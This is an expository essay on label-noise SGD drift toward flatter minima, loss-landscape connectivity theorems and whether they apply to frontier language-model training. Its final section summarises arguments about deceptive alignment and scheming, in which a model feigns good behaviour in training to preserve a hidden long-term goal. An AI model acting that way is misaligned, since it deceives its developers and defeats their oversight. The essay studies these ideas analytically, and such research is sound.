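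Suppose the target is 1, the weights start at (2, ½), η is 0.02 and σ is ½. An error in the fit fades within a few dozen steps, whereas the timescale of the drift, 1/(η²σ²), is 10,000 steps. After 10,000 steps the weights are near (1.4, 0.7), and after 50,000 they are close to (1, 1). Their product stays near 1 throughout, fluctuating by about 0.1.

The weights have moved to a flatter part of the surface. A standard measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The trace is the sum of the curvatures in mutually perpendicular directions. Here the trace at zero loss is v² + w², which falls from 4.25 at (2, ½) to 2 at (1, 1), the lowest value on the hyperbola. The network still computes the same function, so in this example the drift does not change its behaviour.

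Minibatch noise, which comes from SGD's random choice of examples, would not cause this drift. Each example changes the weights in proportion to its error, so the weights stop changing once every error is exactly zero. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, note that minibatch SGD therefore stays at the first zero-loss solution it reaches, however badly that solution performs on new inputs.

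The distinction depends on whether the network can fit the data. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out that label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, once with a target slightly too high and once with a target slightly too low. No network can fit both copies. They suggest that large, hard-to-fit datasets might have a similar effect without added noise, but they do not prove it.

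### Why noise leads to flatter regions

The loss ½g(z)x² shows how this drift arises. The coordinate z runs along the floor of a valley, where x = 0 and the loss is zero, and g(z) is the curvature across the valley at that point. The slope of the loss along the valley is ½g′(z)x². This slope is zero on the floor, but noise keeps moving x away from 0. Because the slope depends on x², displacements to either side push z in the same direction, towards lower curvature.

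Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, analyse this valley for noise of constant strength, described by a temperature T. In training, T is higher when the learning rate is larger or the batches are smaller. Steeper walls hold x closer to the floor, so the average of x² is T/g(z). The average force along the valley is then −½g′(z) · T/g(z), which is the force that an effective potential

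V_eff(z) = (T/2) ln g(z)

would produce. The paper prints T ln g(z), because it drops the factor ½ when it differentiates the loss. We can check the factor by another route. In equilibrium, the probability of a position (x, z) is proportional to e^(−loss/T), and summing over all x gives a probability for z proportional to 1/√g(z). Quadrupling the curvature therefore halves the probability of finding the network at that point, whereas the printed formula would reduce it to a quarter.

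Label noise enters through the gradient of the network's output, so it perturbs the weights more where the curvature is higher. The restoring force is also stronger there, and the two effects cancel, so for small steps the average of x² is ησ²/2 at any curvature. Each step then moves z by −(η²σ²/4)g′(z) on average, which is gradient descent on the curvature g(z) rather than on its logarithm.

### What the theorems guarantee

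In a network with many weights, the trace of the Hessian replaces g. For the loss ½(f − y)² and one example per step, the average movement along the zero-loss set is −η²σ²/4 times the slope of the trace along that set. For the two-weight network, this formula gives the same shrinkage rate as the exact rule, η²σ² per step.

At zero loss, the trace equals the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output over the training examples, so it measures how much small random changes to the weights would disturb the fit. Blanc and colleagues identified this quantity and proved a local result for squared error and smooth models of any architecture. If the trace has a non-zero slope along the zero-loss set at a point, SGD with label noise moves away from that point by a distance of order η^0.4 in η^(−1.6) steps. With η = 0.00001, SGD takes about a hundred million steps to move a distance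 of order 0.01. Damian and colleagues consider such movements too small to affect the network's predictions.

Their own theorem covers longer distances. They show that SGD with label noise behaves like gradient descent on the modified loss

L(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = ησ²/B

where B is the batch size and R is close to a quarter of the Hessian's trace when η is small. Larger batches average out more of the noise and so slow the drift. Larger step sizes speed it up, and they also make R penalize the directions of highest curvature more than the others. Starting near a low-loss point, SGD comes close to a point where the modified loss is nearly stationary, in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ^(1+δ)), apart from logarithmic factors and constants. The exponent δ, at most ½, comes from an assumption that the gradient near the minima is not too small for the size of the loss, a weaker relative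 of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. The theorem also requires smooth outputs and a step size safely below 2 divided by the largest curvature.

The drift takes place over on the order of η^(−2) steps, and *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes its whole path in the limit of small steps. The theorem assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives, that its minima form a smooth surface, and that it curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to that surface. It also assumes that gradient flow from nearby points leads back to the surface. When the network fits all its examples exactly, the curvature condition holds if the tangent kernel has full rank. ReLU networks have kinks, so they do not meet the condition on derivatives.

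With small steps, the drift stays within one connected piece of the zero-loss set. Li and colleagues expect a jump between separate basins to take exponentially many steps in 1/η. On the two-weight surface, noise moves the weights from (2, ½) to (1, 1), but not to the equally flat solution at (−1, −1), which lies on the other branch. Connectedness theorems are therefore relevant to how far the drift could in principle carry a network, while the curvature determines its direction.

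The drift may also stop at a point that is flatter than its surroundings but not the flattest overall. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) rules this out for certain networks with one hidden layer. From any starting point, label-noise SGD with a small enough step size gets within ε of the lowest trace on the zero-loss set after about log(1/ε)/(η²σ²) steps, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The result requires output weights all fixed at 1 and linearly independent training inputs, so there can be no more examples than input coordinates. The activation must also meet conditions that z³ + z satisfies but ReLU does not.

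At the flattest solution, all m neurons receive the same weighted input on each training example, so each contributes an equal share yᵢ/m of the target. This doesn't determine the network's output on every new input. Suppose a network sums the outputs of two neurons with activation z³ + z, and its only training example has input (1, 0) and target 4. At the flattest solution, each neuron's first weight is 1 and its output is 2. Each neuron's second weight never changes, because the second input coordinate is zero throughout training. On the new input (1, 1), the network outputs 4 if both second weights started at 0, and 9.75 if both started at 0.5.

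### A drift from one feature to another

In a slightly larger network, the drift can reverse the output on a new input. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

and suppose that the only training input is (1, 2), with target 1. The network fits it whenever u₁v₁ + 2u₂v₂ = 1. It can rely on the first feature alone, with u₁v₁ = 1, or on the second alone, with u₂v₂ = ½, or on any mixture. The new input (1, −2) separates these solutions, because the first feature alone gives +1 and the second alone gives −1.

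Gradient descent from small initial weights leads to a solution that uses mostly the second feature. This feature's value in the training input is twice as large as the first's, so its weights grow twice as fast in relative terms. If all four weights start at 0.01 and the steps are very small, the second feature supplies 99% of the training output once the network is trained, and the network outputs −0.99 for the new input.

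The flattest solution uses the first feature instead. At zero loss, the Hessian's trace is u₁² + v₁² + 4(u₂² + v₂²). With equal weights within each pair, this is 4 if the network relies only on the second feature and 2 if it relies only on the first. The second feature needs smaller weights, but disturbing those weights has twice the effect on the output.

We can follow the drift exactly because the two weights in each pair stay equal. Call them a for the first feature and b for the second. Each step multiplies a by 1 − ηr and b by 1 − 2ηr, and therefore multiplies a²/b by

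(1 − ηr)²/(1 − 2ηr) = 1 + η²r²/(1 − 2ηr)

Gradient flow conserves a²/b, so the small start still matters after training has fitted the example. Label noise makes this ratio grow by a factor of e about every 1/(η²σ²) steps. With η = 0.02 and σ = ½ again, the average values change as follows.

| Steps with label noise | Share of training output from first feature | Trace of the Hessian | Output for (1, −2) |
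|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 20,000 | 6% | 3.9 | −0.9 |
| 40,000 | 36% | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| 60,000 | 93% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 80,000 | Nearly 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The average output on the training input stays near 1 throughout, so monitoring only the fit would not reveal the change. If the two features corresponded to two goals that agree in training, the drift would have replaced one goal with the other. Whether that is an improvement depends on which feature the designers wanted. The scale of the inputs determines the direction of the drift. If the second feature were measured in units four times as large, so that its training value was ½ instead of 2, it would be the flatter choice.

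Li and colleagues analyse a model of this kind in which the drift does help. The correct answer depends on only κ of d features, and the model represents each coefficient as a difference of two squares. Label-noise SGD finds the correct coefficients from almost any start, using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Gradient descent in the nearly linear regime, where the features hardly change, needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 10,000 features and 1,000 random examples, gradient descent in this regime has an expected error at least 90% as large as the error from always predicting zero.

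### Experiments with label noise

Blanc and colleagues illustrated the effect by training one-hidden-layer ReLU networks to fit a curve through 12 points. Plain SGD fitted the points from each of five random starts, but the five curves differed visibly between the points. With label noise, ten random starts all led to simple curves, close to straight lines between neighbouring points. In a separate run with label noise, the network fitted its data first and only much later shortened its curve to a length of about 4.3, compared with about 5.2 in a run without label noise. Here the drift changed the network's outputs on new inputs and removed much of the influence of the starting point.

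Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise could move image networks away from solutions with low test accuracy. They started ResNet-18 networks at two points with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other came from a network that had first memorized random labels, as in the experiment by Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, and had a test accuracy of 48%. They then continued training without weight decay or data augmentation, giving each example a random wrong label with probability 0.2 at each step.

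Networks trained from the first starting point matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random initialization, and those trained from the second came within one percentage point of it. The Hessian's trace fell as accuracy rose. Momentum of 0.9, which multiplies λ by ten in the theory, improved the results further. These experiments agree with the theorem, but the correlation alone doesn't prove that flatness improved accuracy. The theorem also excludes ReLUs, which ResNet-18 uses.

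Label noise can also undo the tendency of very wide networks to stay near their starting weights. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, study networks that output a sum of terms aᵢ(wᵢ · x), where wᵢ holds neuron i's input weights and aᵢ is its output weight. For each neuron, one step changes the difference between the squared input and output weights by

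η²r²(aᵢ²‖x‖² − (wᵢ · x)²)

which reduces to the two-weight rule when x is the single number 1. The output weights start small in their set-up, so the second term usually dominates and the input weights shrink.

For m neurons, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every neuron's input weights are further than 1/√m from their initial values after 384√(log m)/(η²σ²√m) steps. Their conditions include Gaussian inputs and a very small learning rate. Training can therefore reach the solution nearest the start when the network first fits its data, then move away from it. In their test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, random label flips raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and the networks kept more of their accuracy when a given share of their weights was removed.

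### Noise on the paths between trained networks

The same mechanism may explain why training rarely travels along the low-loss paths found between networks. Di Carlo and colleagues trained image networks called Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then connected the trained networks using an automated version of the nudged elastic band. The loss along each path was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends, measured by either the Hessian's trace or its largest eigenvalue.

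To see which way the noise pushed the weights, they placed networks at points along one path and trained them with a modified form of SGD. After every 15 steps, the method moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, and those that started farther from the ends took longer. Smaller batches and larger learning rates sped up the return, as expected if noise causes it. Near the end of the path, the networks even moved to a slightly higher loss. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and SGD with momentum both produced a stronger effect than plain SGD.

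Cross-entropy loss can't reach zero, so minibatch noise could act on these networks without any added label noise. Di Carlo and colleagues call the regions of high curvature "entropic barriers" and describe crossing them as extremely unlikely. The formula (T/2) ln g supports this only if the curvature rises in many directions at once. Doubling the curvature in one direction leaves the network 71% as likely to be there, while doubling it in 100 directions reduces the probability by a factor of about 10¹⁵, because the effects multiply. On the path for which they measured the spectrum, the leading curvatures all rose together, which favours the second case, although real SGD noise doesn't have the constant strength that the formula assumes.

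The evidence for confinement is weaker when the networks can move freely. When they were not regularly returned to the path, SGD moved them off it in other directions. The experiment therefore shows that noise opposes movement along this path, but it does not show that every route between the two networks has high curvature in the middle. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their path-finding methods may favour certain kinds of path.

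They also repeated an experiment by Frankle and co-authors in which copies of a network separate partway through training. For some later separation times, the straight line between the copies no longer had a loss barrier, but the curvature still rose along it. They found the same pattern with a larger network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Noise may therefore still keep networks apart late in training, when the loss no longer does.

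### Drift in language models

Language models rarely reach zero loss because text is unpredictable. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. The best possible model gives each a probability of ½, and its cross-entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. But each training example contains only one of the two words, so the gradient with respect to the model's score for the first word is either ½ or −½. These gradients average to zero but have a variance of ¼.

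The curvature of the loss in that score is also ¼. The gradient's variance equals the curvature whenever a model's probabilities are exactly right, and with label noise the two are proportional. Minibatch noise alone should therefore produce a drift towards a lower trace. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for SGD on language models that have reached the lowest possible loss.

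To test this, the researchers needed text whose true word probabilities they could calculate. They generated some from artificial grammars and some from an existing language model, OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They then trained transformers of 2 million to 730 million parameters to predict missing words. After the pretraining loss had levelled off, further pretraining still improved the models' accuracy on later classification tasks. Among models with nearly the same pretraining loss, those with a lower Hessian trace did better on these tasks.

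At the lowest possible loss, all models give the same correct word probabilities, so the improvement must come from their internal representations, which the later tasks use. Liu and colleagues also trained models that had the same pretraining loss but did worse on later tasks, by adding an objective designed to worsen that performance. Models that predict text equally well can therefore respond differently to fine-tuning.

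The experiments leave some doubt about what caused the gain. The pretraining loss was still slowly approaching its minimum, so part of the gain could come from small improvements in prediction. Liu and colleagues also trained their transformers with AdamW, whereas their theorem is about SGD. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) argues that Adam, on which AdamW is based, lowers a different measure of sharpness near the minima. If so, the two optimizers could drift towards different solutions, even from the same starting point.

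Liu and colleagues consider it computationally difficult to reach the lowest possible loss on real, large-scale text. Until a model reaches it, the ordinary gradient keeps changing the weights and predictions while noise also acts. A change in behaviour could come from either, so it is not by itself evidence of drift along a set of equally good solutions.

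## Whether frontier language-model training meets the assumptions

Current language models fall far short of the conditions in the connectivity theorems. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the models' loss landscapes may still have no bad valleys.

Two open-weight models from 2026 illustrate the gap. Solar Open has about 100 billion parameters, and its developers planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens (*Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Both are mixture-of-experts transformers, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small feed-forward networks in a layer.

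### Trillions of contexts

Almost every token in the training text supplies one example. The input is the context (the text before the token), and the target is the token itself. DeepSeek packs several documents into one training sequence but blocks attention between them, so each context stays within one document.

The theorems require distinct inputs, but short contexts recur often. We can merge the repeats into one input and add their losses. Suppose the same context comes before "tea" in two documents and before "coffee" in one. The combined loss is −2 ln p(tea) − ln p(coffee), which is still convex in the network's outputs, and Nguyen allows any convex loss. The combined loss is lowest, at about 1.91, when the model gives "tea" a probability of ⅔ and "coffee" ⅓. The lowest possible training loss is then above zero, but the theorem on bad valleys doesn't require it to be zero.

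After merging, N is the number of distinct contexts. Long contexts rarely recur unless whole documents do, so N remains in the trillions. Even if every document in Solar Open's training text appeared ten times, N would still be about two trillion.

Each Solar Open layer has 129 experts with 1,280 neurons each, for a total of 165,120. If N is 20 trillion, that is about 120 million times too few. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1,182,720 neurons per layer by the same count, and a single training batch of up to 94.4 million tokens contains about 80 times as many examples as a layer has neurons. If a layer with 20 trillion neurons were added to Solar Open, each neuron would need 4,096 input weights, and the layer would have more than 800,000 times as many parameters as the whole model has now.

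### Widths that grow towards the output

If the wide layer is not the last hidden layer, Nguyen's theorem also requires the later layers to get strictly narrower up to the output. Transformers instead get wider at the output. Solar Open, for example, passes a vector of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, then turns it into 196,608 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, so the output is 48 times as wide as the layer before it.

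The proof requires narrowing layers because it works backwards from the target outputs. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 196,608 scores cannot produce most lists of scores, so this backward calculation fails at the first step.

A model may still be able to fit its examples. Suppose the final vector had only two coordinates. We could space the output weights of all 196,608 tokens evenly around a circle and point the vector at the weights of the correct next token. That token would get the highest score, and lengthening the vector would push that token's probability towards 1. But the two likeliest tokens would always be neighbours on the circle, so "tea" and "coffee" could not be the top two unless they were neighbours. With 4,096 coordinates the restriction is much milder, and it matters more for matching probabilities than for picking a single correct token.

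The corollary by Nguyen and colleagues that needs widths of order √N also requires much wider layers when the vocabulary is large. Its inequality contains the factor ⌊(b − k)/(4m)⌋, where b is the width of the last hidden layer, k is the number of neurons kept in it, and m is the number of outputs, here the vocabulary size. This factor is zero unless b − k is at least 4m. Since k is at least half of b, the last hidden layer must be at least eight times as wide as the output. For Solar Open this means 1,572,864 neurons, 384 times its width of 4,096. If the last two hidden layers have the same width, the inequality requires a width of about 4√(mN), or 7.9 billion, while √N is about 4.5 million.

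| Result | What Solar Open would need | What it has |
|---|---|---|
| No bad valleys | About 20 trillion neurons in one layer | 165,120, counting all experts |
| Connected sublevel sets | About 20 trillion neurons in the first hidden layer, then narrowing layers | 165,120 at most, and an output 48 times as wide as the layer before it |
| Some solutions connected, √N corollary | 7.9 billion neurons in each of the last two hidden layers | 4,096 before the output |
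| Some solutions connected, separable classes | 393,216 neurons in every hidden layer | 4,096 before the output |

The separability condition in the last row also fails, because no boundary can separate two classes when the same context comes before "tea" in one document and "coffee" in another.

### Components that the proofs leave out

These theorems all cover fully connected networks, whereas transformers also have attention, normalization and other components. It looks possible to adapt the proofs to some of these differences. For example, Nguyen's proof changes the biases of idle neurons to give them new responses, but the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) have no biases in their linear layers. Biases are essential in the earlier example with the inputs 1 and 2, because a neuron without one always responds to the two inputs in the same proportion. But two contexts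 in a transformer rarely produce vectors that point in exactly the same direction, so changing the input weights could probably give idle neurons new responses instead. The general bound by Nguyen and colleagues also holds without biases.

The router is a more serious obstacle. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it picks 6 of 384 experts for each token, plus one that every token uses. When two experts are almost tied for sixth place, a tiny change in the weights can swap them and make the output jump. The loss can then jump along a continuous path through the weights, but the proofs assume the loss is continuous. The first three layers avoid this problem because they assign experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity.

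DeepSeek also changes the routing when the loss spikes. For a while, older weights choose the experts and the current weights process the text. During these periods, the loss depends on the older weights as well as the current ones, so training isn't moving over a fixed loss surface.

The activation also differs from the one in Nguyen's main theorems, which assume that each neuron applies a strictly monotonic function to one weighted sum of its inputs. DeepSeek-V4 uses SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through Swish. DeepSeek also limits one sum to between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10, so the neuron stops responding to changes in a sum beyond its limit.

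As described earlier, weight decay means that changing an idle neuron's weights can increase the training objective. DeepSeek sets weight decay to 0.1. The optimizer doesn't affect the theorems about the loss surface, but it affects whether a proof about gradient descent applies to actual training. DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon for most weights and AdamW for the rest. Its successor uses Muon, AdamW and a third rule for its input embeddings and output layer, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

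### Text that training sees about once

The theorems are about the loss on a fixed list of examples, but pretraining mostly uses each example once, so it is unclear how far they apply even to a model that meets all these conditions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, planned the learning rate of their 32-billion-parameter model for one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped after 5.5 trillion. The collection can contain repeated documents, so this is only approximately a single pass.

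When every batch is a fresh random sample, the average gradient step follows the slope of the expected loss,

L̄(θ) = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

where the average is over all the text that the source could produce. With many passes through the same data, the weights come to depend on the particular examples, and training increasingly follows the loss on those examples instead.

The models that minimise training loss and expected loss can be very different. Suppose two tokens are equally likely after some context, but the training text contains the context only once, followed by the first token. A model that gives this token a probability of 99% has a training loss of 0.01 on that example. Its expected loss is 2.31, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both tokens a probability of ½. Fitting every example exactly would therefore be a mistake, but single-pass training has little tendency to do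 so because the next batch contains different text.

For the expected loss, the number of possible contexts replaces N. Text consists of discrete tokens, so this number is finite, but with Solar Open's vocabulary and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, it has more than 21,000 digits.

Venturi and colleagues construct bad valleys for networks with one hidden layer of any given width. These valleys have positive volume, so a random starting point has some chance of landing in one. But they depend on specially chosen data distributions, and nobody has shown that ordinary text creates similar valleys for transformers.

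### What a model can store

Memorization experiments give a separate estimate of how far pretraining is from fitting every example. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-type transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per sequence. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits the trained model's predictions would save in encoding the data.

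Morris and colleagues found that models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision didn't store data. They note that gradient descent may not find the best solution, so these figures are lower bounds on capacity.

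The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and none was a mixture of experts, so extending the figure to today's models gives only a rough estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Storage per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in Morris and colleagues | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.002 bits |
| Solar Open | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 0.018 bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 0.17 bits |

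To reproduce its training text exactly, a model must store whatever it cannot predict. If even an excellent language model leaves two bits of uncertainty per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text would contain 66 trillion unpredictable bits, about 11 times what DeepSeek-V4-Pro could store. For Solar Open, the factor would be about 110.

Other experiments find lower capacities, which would widen the gap. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers trained on random labels. Capacity depends on the model and the task, but neither model could memorize its pretraining text at any of these values.

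Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual examples and began to predict new text better. They mention that this may happen because a model without room for each example has to share information between examples. When language models are trained on trillions of tokens, the data far exceeds their capacity.

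Frontier models also have too few parameters for the convergence argument based on the tangent kernel, which needs at least one parameter per example. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about one parameter for every 20 training tokens.

### What may still hold for transformers

None of this implies that language models have bad valleys. Linear networks cannot memorize arbitrary labels, yet they have no bad valleys under squared error. Researchers have also measured straight low-loss paths between separately pretrained models, which shows that some connections exist at ordinary widths.

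One step of the proofs works for transformers of any size. A transformer multiplies its final vectors by an output matrix to get the token scores, and cross-entropy is convex in those scores. If the model doesn't share this matrix with its input embeddings, we can move the matrix in a straight line to the one with the lowest loss for the current vectors, and the loss never rises on the way. Attention, normalization and routing don't affect this argument, because everything before the output matrix stays fixed. The argument also works for the expected loss, but it doesn't guarantee a descent path to better final vectors.

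The general bound by Nguyen and colleagues, which relies on retrained subnetworks, might also extend to transformers. It holds for the expected loss and requires no minimum width. If a language model could lose half its width and recover most of its performance through retraining, a similar bound for transformers would give a path of fairly low loss. But their proof is for fully connected networks, so someone would have to adapt it to attention and to vectors that every layer shares.

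Gao and co-authors proved in 2024 that gradient flow trains a transformer to a global minimum in the limit of infinite width and depth, if weight decay is weak enough. In 2025, Qin and co-authors proved that gradient descent converges exponentially fast for a transformer with attention, a feed-forward network and residual connections, from a suitable starting point. The speed depends on how close the attention layer's output matrix is to losing rank, which the residual connections help prevent. Neither result covers a model with Solar Open's dimensions trained for about one pass over 20 trillion tokens.

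Similarly, Morris and colleagues cite several theoretical estimates of memorization capacity, but note that none yet covers modern transformers with many layers.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Fine-tuning comes closer to the conditions because it often uses far less data than pretraining and may go through it several times. Suppose a company fine-tunes DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That gives a million contexts, fewer than the 1,182,720 neurons in one of the model's layers. But the router sends each token through only 21,504 of those neurons, so the full count overstates how closely the model meets the conditions. The model also still has the components that the proofs leave out.

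Developers often save memory by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. With a rank r of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Such a small addition can still memorize a useful amount of data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of about 2 bits per trained parameter, measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. At that rate, the rank-16 addition to a single matrix could store about 370 random sequences of 704 bits each. A typical adapter changes many matrices, so it could fit a small dataset exactly.

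The product BA makes the loss non-convex, just as the product vw does on the two-weight surface. Jang, Lee and Ryu studied this problem in 2024 for fine-tuning that changes the weights so little that the outputs remain nearly linear in the changes. The loss would then be convex if training could change W freely. They proved that bad local minima also disappear under LoRA if

r(r + 1)/2 > KN

where K is the number of outputs. Their loss includes weight decay on A and B, and the result holds for almost every choice of a small random term added to the loss. For 1,000 examples with one output each, a rank of 45 is enough.

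The condition is much harder to meet when a model predicts tokens from its whole vocabulary. With Solar Open's 196,608 outputs, a single example would require a rank of 627, and 43 examples a rank above 4,096. The theorem is therefore more useful for tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive, where only a few outputs matter.

Kim, Kim and Ryu dropped the assumption of near-linearity in 2025. Their main result assumes that some low-rank solution has the lowest possible loss and that the curvature of the loss meets certain conditions. Under these assumptions, training ends either at a global minimum where BA has low rank and is small, or at a quite different solution where BA has high rank and is large. They argue that standard practice favours the first outcome, because BA starts at zero and weight decay keeps it small.

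On the two-weight surface, a LoRA-style start sets v to 0 and w to a random value such as 1. The product is then zero, as it is at the saddle at the origin, but the slope in v is not zero. Gradient descent with very small steps goes to v ≈ 0.79 and w ≈ 1.27, where the loss is zero.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

After pretraining, DeepSeek fine-tunes separate specialist models on example answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains them with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, each specialist generates answers and gets rewards for them, so training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss. The counterpart of a sublevel set is a superlevel set, which contains all the policies with a reward of at least c. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

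Zeng, Doan and Romberg proved in 2023 that these sets are connected when the policy can choose its probabilities freely in every state. Their proof looks at how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The average reward is

J = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

where μ(s, a) is the frequency of action a in state s and r(s, a) is its reward. If we gradually mix the frequencies of two policies, the reward moves in a straight line between their rewards, so it never falls below the lower one. Each mixture of frequencies also corresponds to an actual policy, which we can find by dividing the frequency of each action by the total for its state.

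The argument requires the state to contain everything relevant. Suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions and gets a reward of 1 if it turns the same way at both. If it remembers its first turn, it can switch from always going right to always going left without losing any reward. It first learns to go left at the second junction after a left turn at the first. Since it never turns left at the first, this response is unused, like an idle neuron, and changing it doesn't affect the reward. The robot can then gradually change its first turn from right to left.

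Without memory, the robot turns right with probability p at the first junction and, independently, with probability q at the second. The expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Every path from p = q = 1 to p = q = 0 crosses a point where p + q = 1, and the reward there is at most ½. The two perfect policies therefore lie in separate pieces of the superlevel set for any reward threshold above ½. A language model can read its earlier tokens, so it resembles the robot with memory as long as the relevant text stays in its context.

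Zeng and co-authors extended their result to policies computed by the kind of neural network in Nguyen's theorem, with the required width depending on the number of states instead of N. For a language model, each possible context is a state, so the required width is again far beyond what is practical.

A connected superlevel set doesn't ensure that training finds better policies, because a policy learns only from the answers it generates. Suppose an answer is either right or wrong, and a single parameter s gives the right one a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The expected reward is p, and its slope in s is p(1 − p), so if p is one in a million, the slope is about one in a million. Training on a written example of the right answer would instead minimize −ln p, whose slope has a size of 1 − p, or almost 1. Raising s always improves both objectives, but with very small steps, reinforcement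 learning takes about a million units of time to raise p to ½, while training on the example takes about 15.

When training relies on sampled answers, the signal can disappear. DeepSeek uses GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the comparison provides no signal. If the model answers a question correctly one time in a thousand, only about 1.6% of 16-answer groups contain a right answer.

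For tasks that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek has the model judge answers, and trains it to judge and answer at the same time. The reward for a given answer can therefore change as the weights change, but Zeng and co-authors' proof that the sets are connected assumes fixed rewards.

DeepSeek finally combines the specialists into a single model, again training on the model's own answers. The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which compares the model's probabilities p with a specialist's probabilities q. This loss is not convex in the model's scores, so it violates one of Nguyen's conditions. For example, if the specialist gives each of two tokens probability 1/2, the loss is zero when the model's two scores are equal and levels off towards 0.69 as they move apart, whereas a convex function that starts to rise cannot level off.

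For a fixed set of contexts, a wide enough network still has a descent path, because this loss is convex in the probabilities. We can move the probabilities, rather than the scores, in a straight line towards the specialist's. A network that meets Nguyen's other conditions can follow any continuous path of outputs, including this one.

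## Whether the theorems lift limits on which goals can be learned

Even a theorem that fully covered language models would describe only their training loss, while arguments about which goals AI systems will learn mostly compare solutions with equally low loss. These arguments rely on two kinds of obstacle that are easy to confuse. One is a barrier, which means that every path from the current network to one with a particular goal passes through settings with higher loss. The other is a missing gradient, which means that a path without higher loss may exist, but the slope at the current network does not lead along it. The connectivity theorems rule out barriers but not missing gradients.

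### Goals that look the same in training

Much of the debate is about models that behave well in training for the wrong reason. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) calls this deceptive alignment. Such a model has a long-term aim of its own and knows that it is in training. It does what its developers want so that training leaves its aim intact and it can pursue that aim later. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith calls such models schemers if they do this to gain power for themselves or other AIs.

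evhub compares the deceptive model with two aligned ones. One has the developers' goal itself, and the other aims at whatever the developers want and works out what that is. He assumes that training is thorough enough for all three to understand the developers' wishes and behave perfectly, so the training loss can't tell them apart. Which one training produces then depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to end at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In his simplest illustration, a classifier learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, it could go by colour or by shape, and he reports that it always goes by colour.

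He then considers two accounts of these biases. One is high path dependence, in which small differences between training runs can lead to models that behave very differently on new inputs, as with the BERT copies. Predicting the result then depends on how many steps it takes to reach each kind of model and how much each step improves performance.

On this account, a model begins with rough substitute goals, such as collecting gold things. Refining these goals brings diminishing gains, while the model keeps learning about the world, including how its own training works. Eventually it has learned more about what its developers want than its goals reflect. evhub argues that the quickest way to use this knowledge is to remove the time limit from an existing goal, whereas correcting the goal itself would take many small repairs. A model with the goal of collecting gold coins indefinitely has a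 reason to do exactly what training rewards, so that it can collect coins later. In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk objects that removing the time limit may not be so simple, because the model must also be able to plan over long periods. He adds that pointing the model at its own understanding of the training objective might be just as easy.

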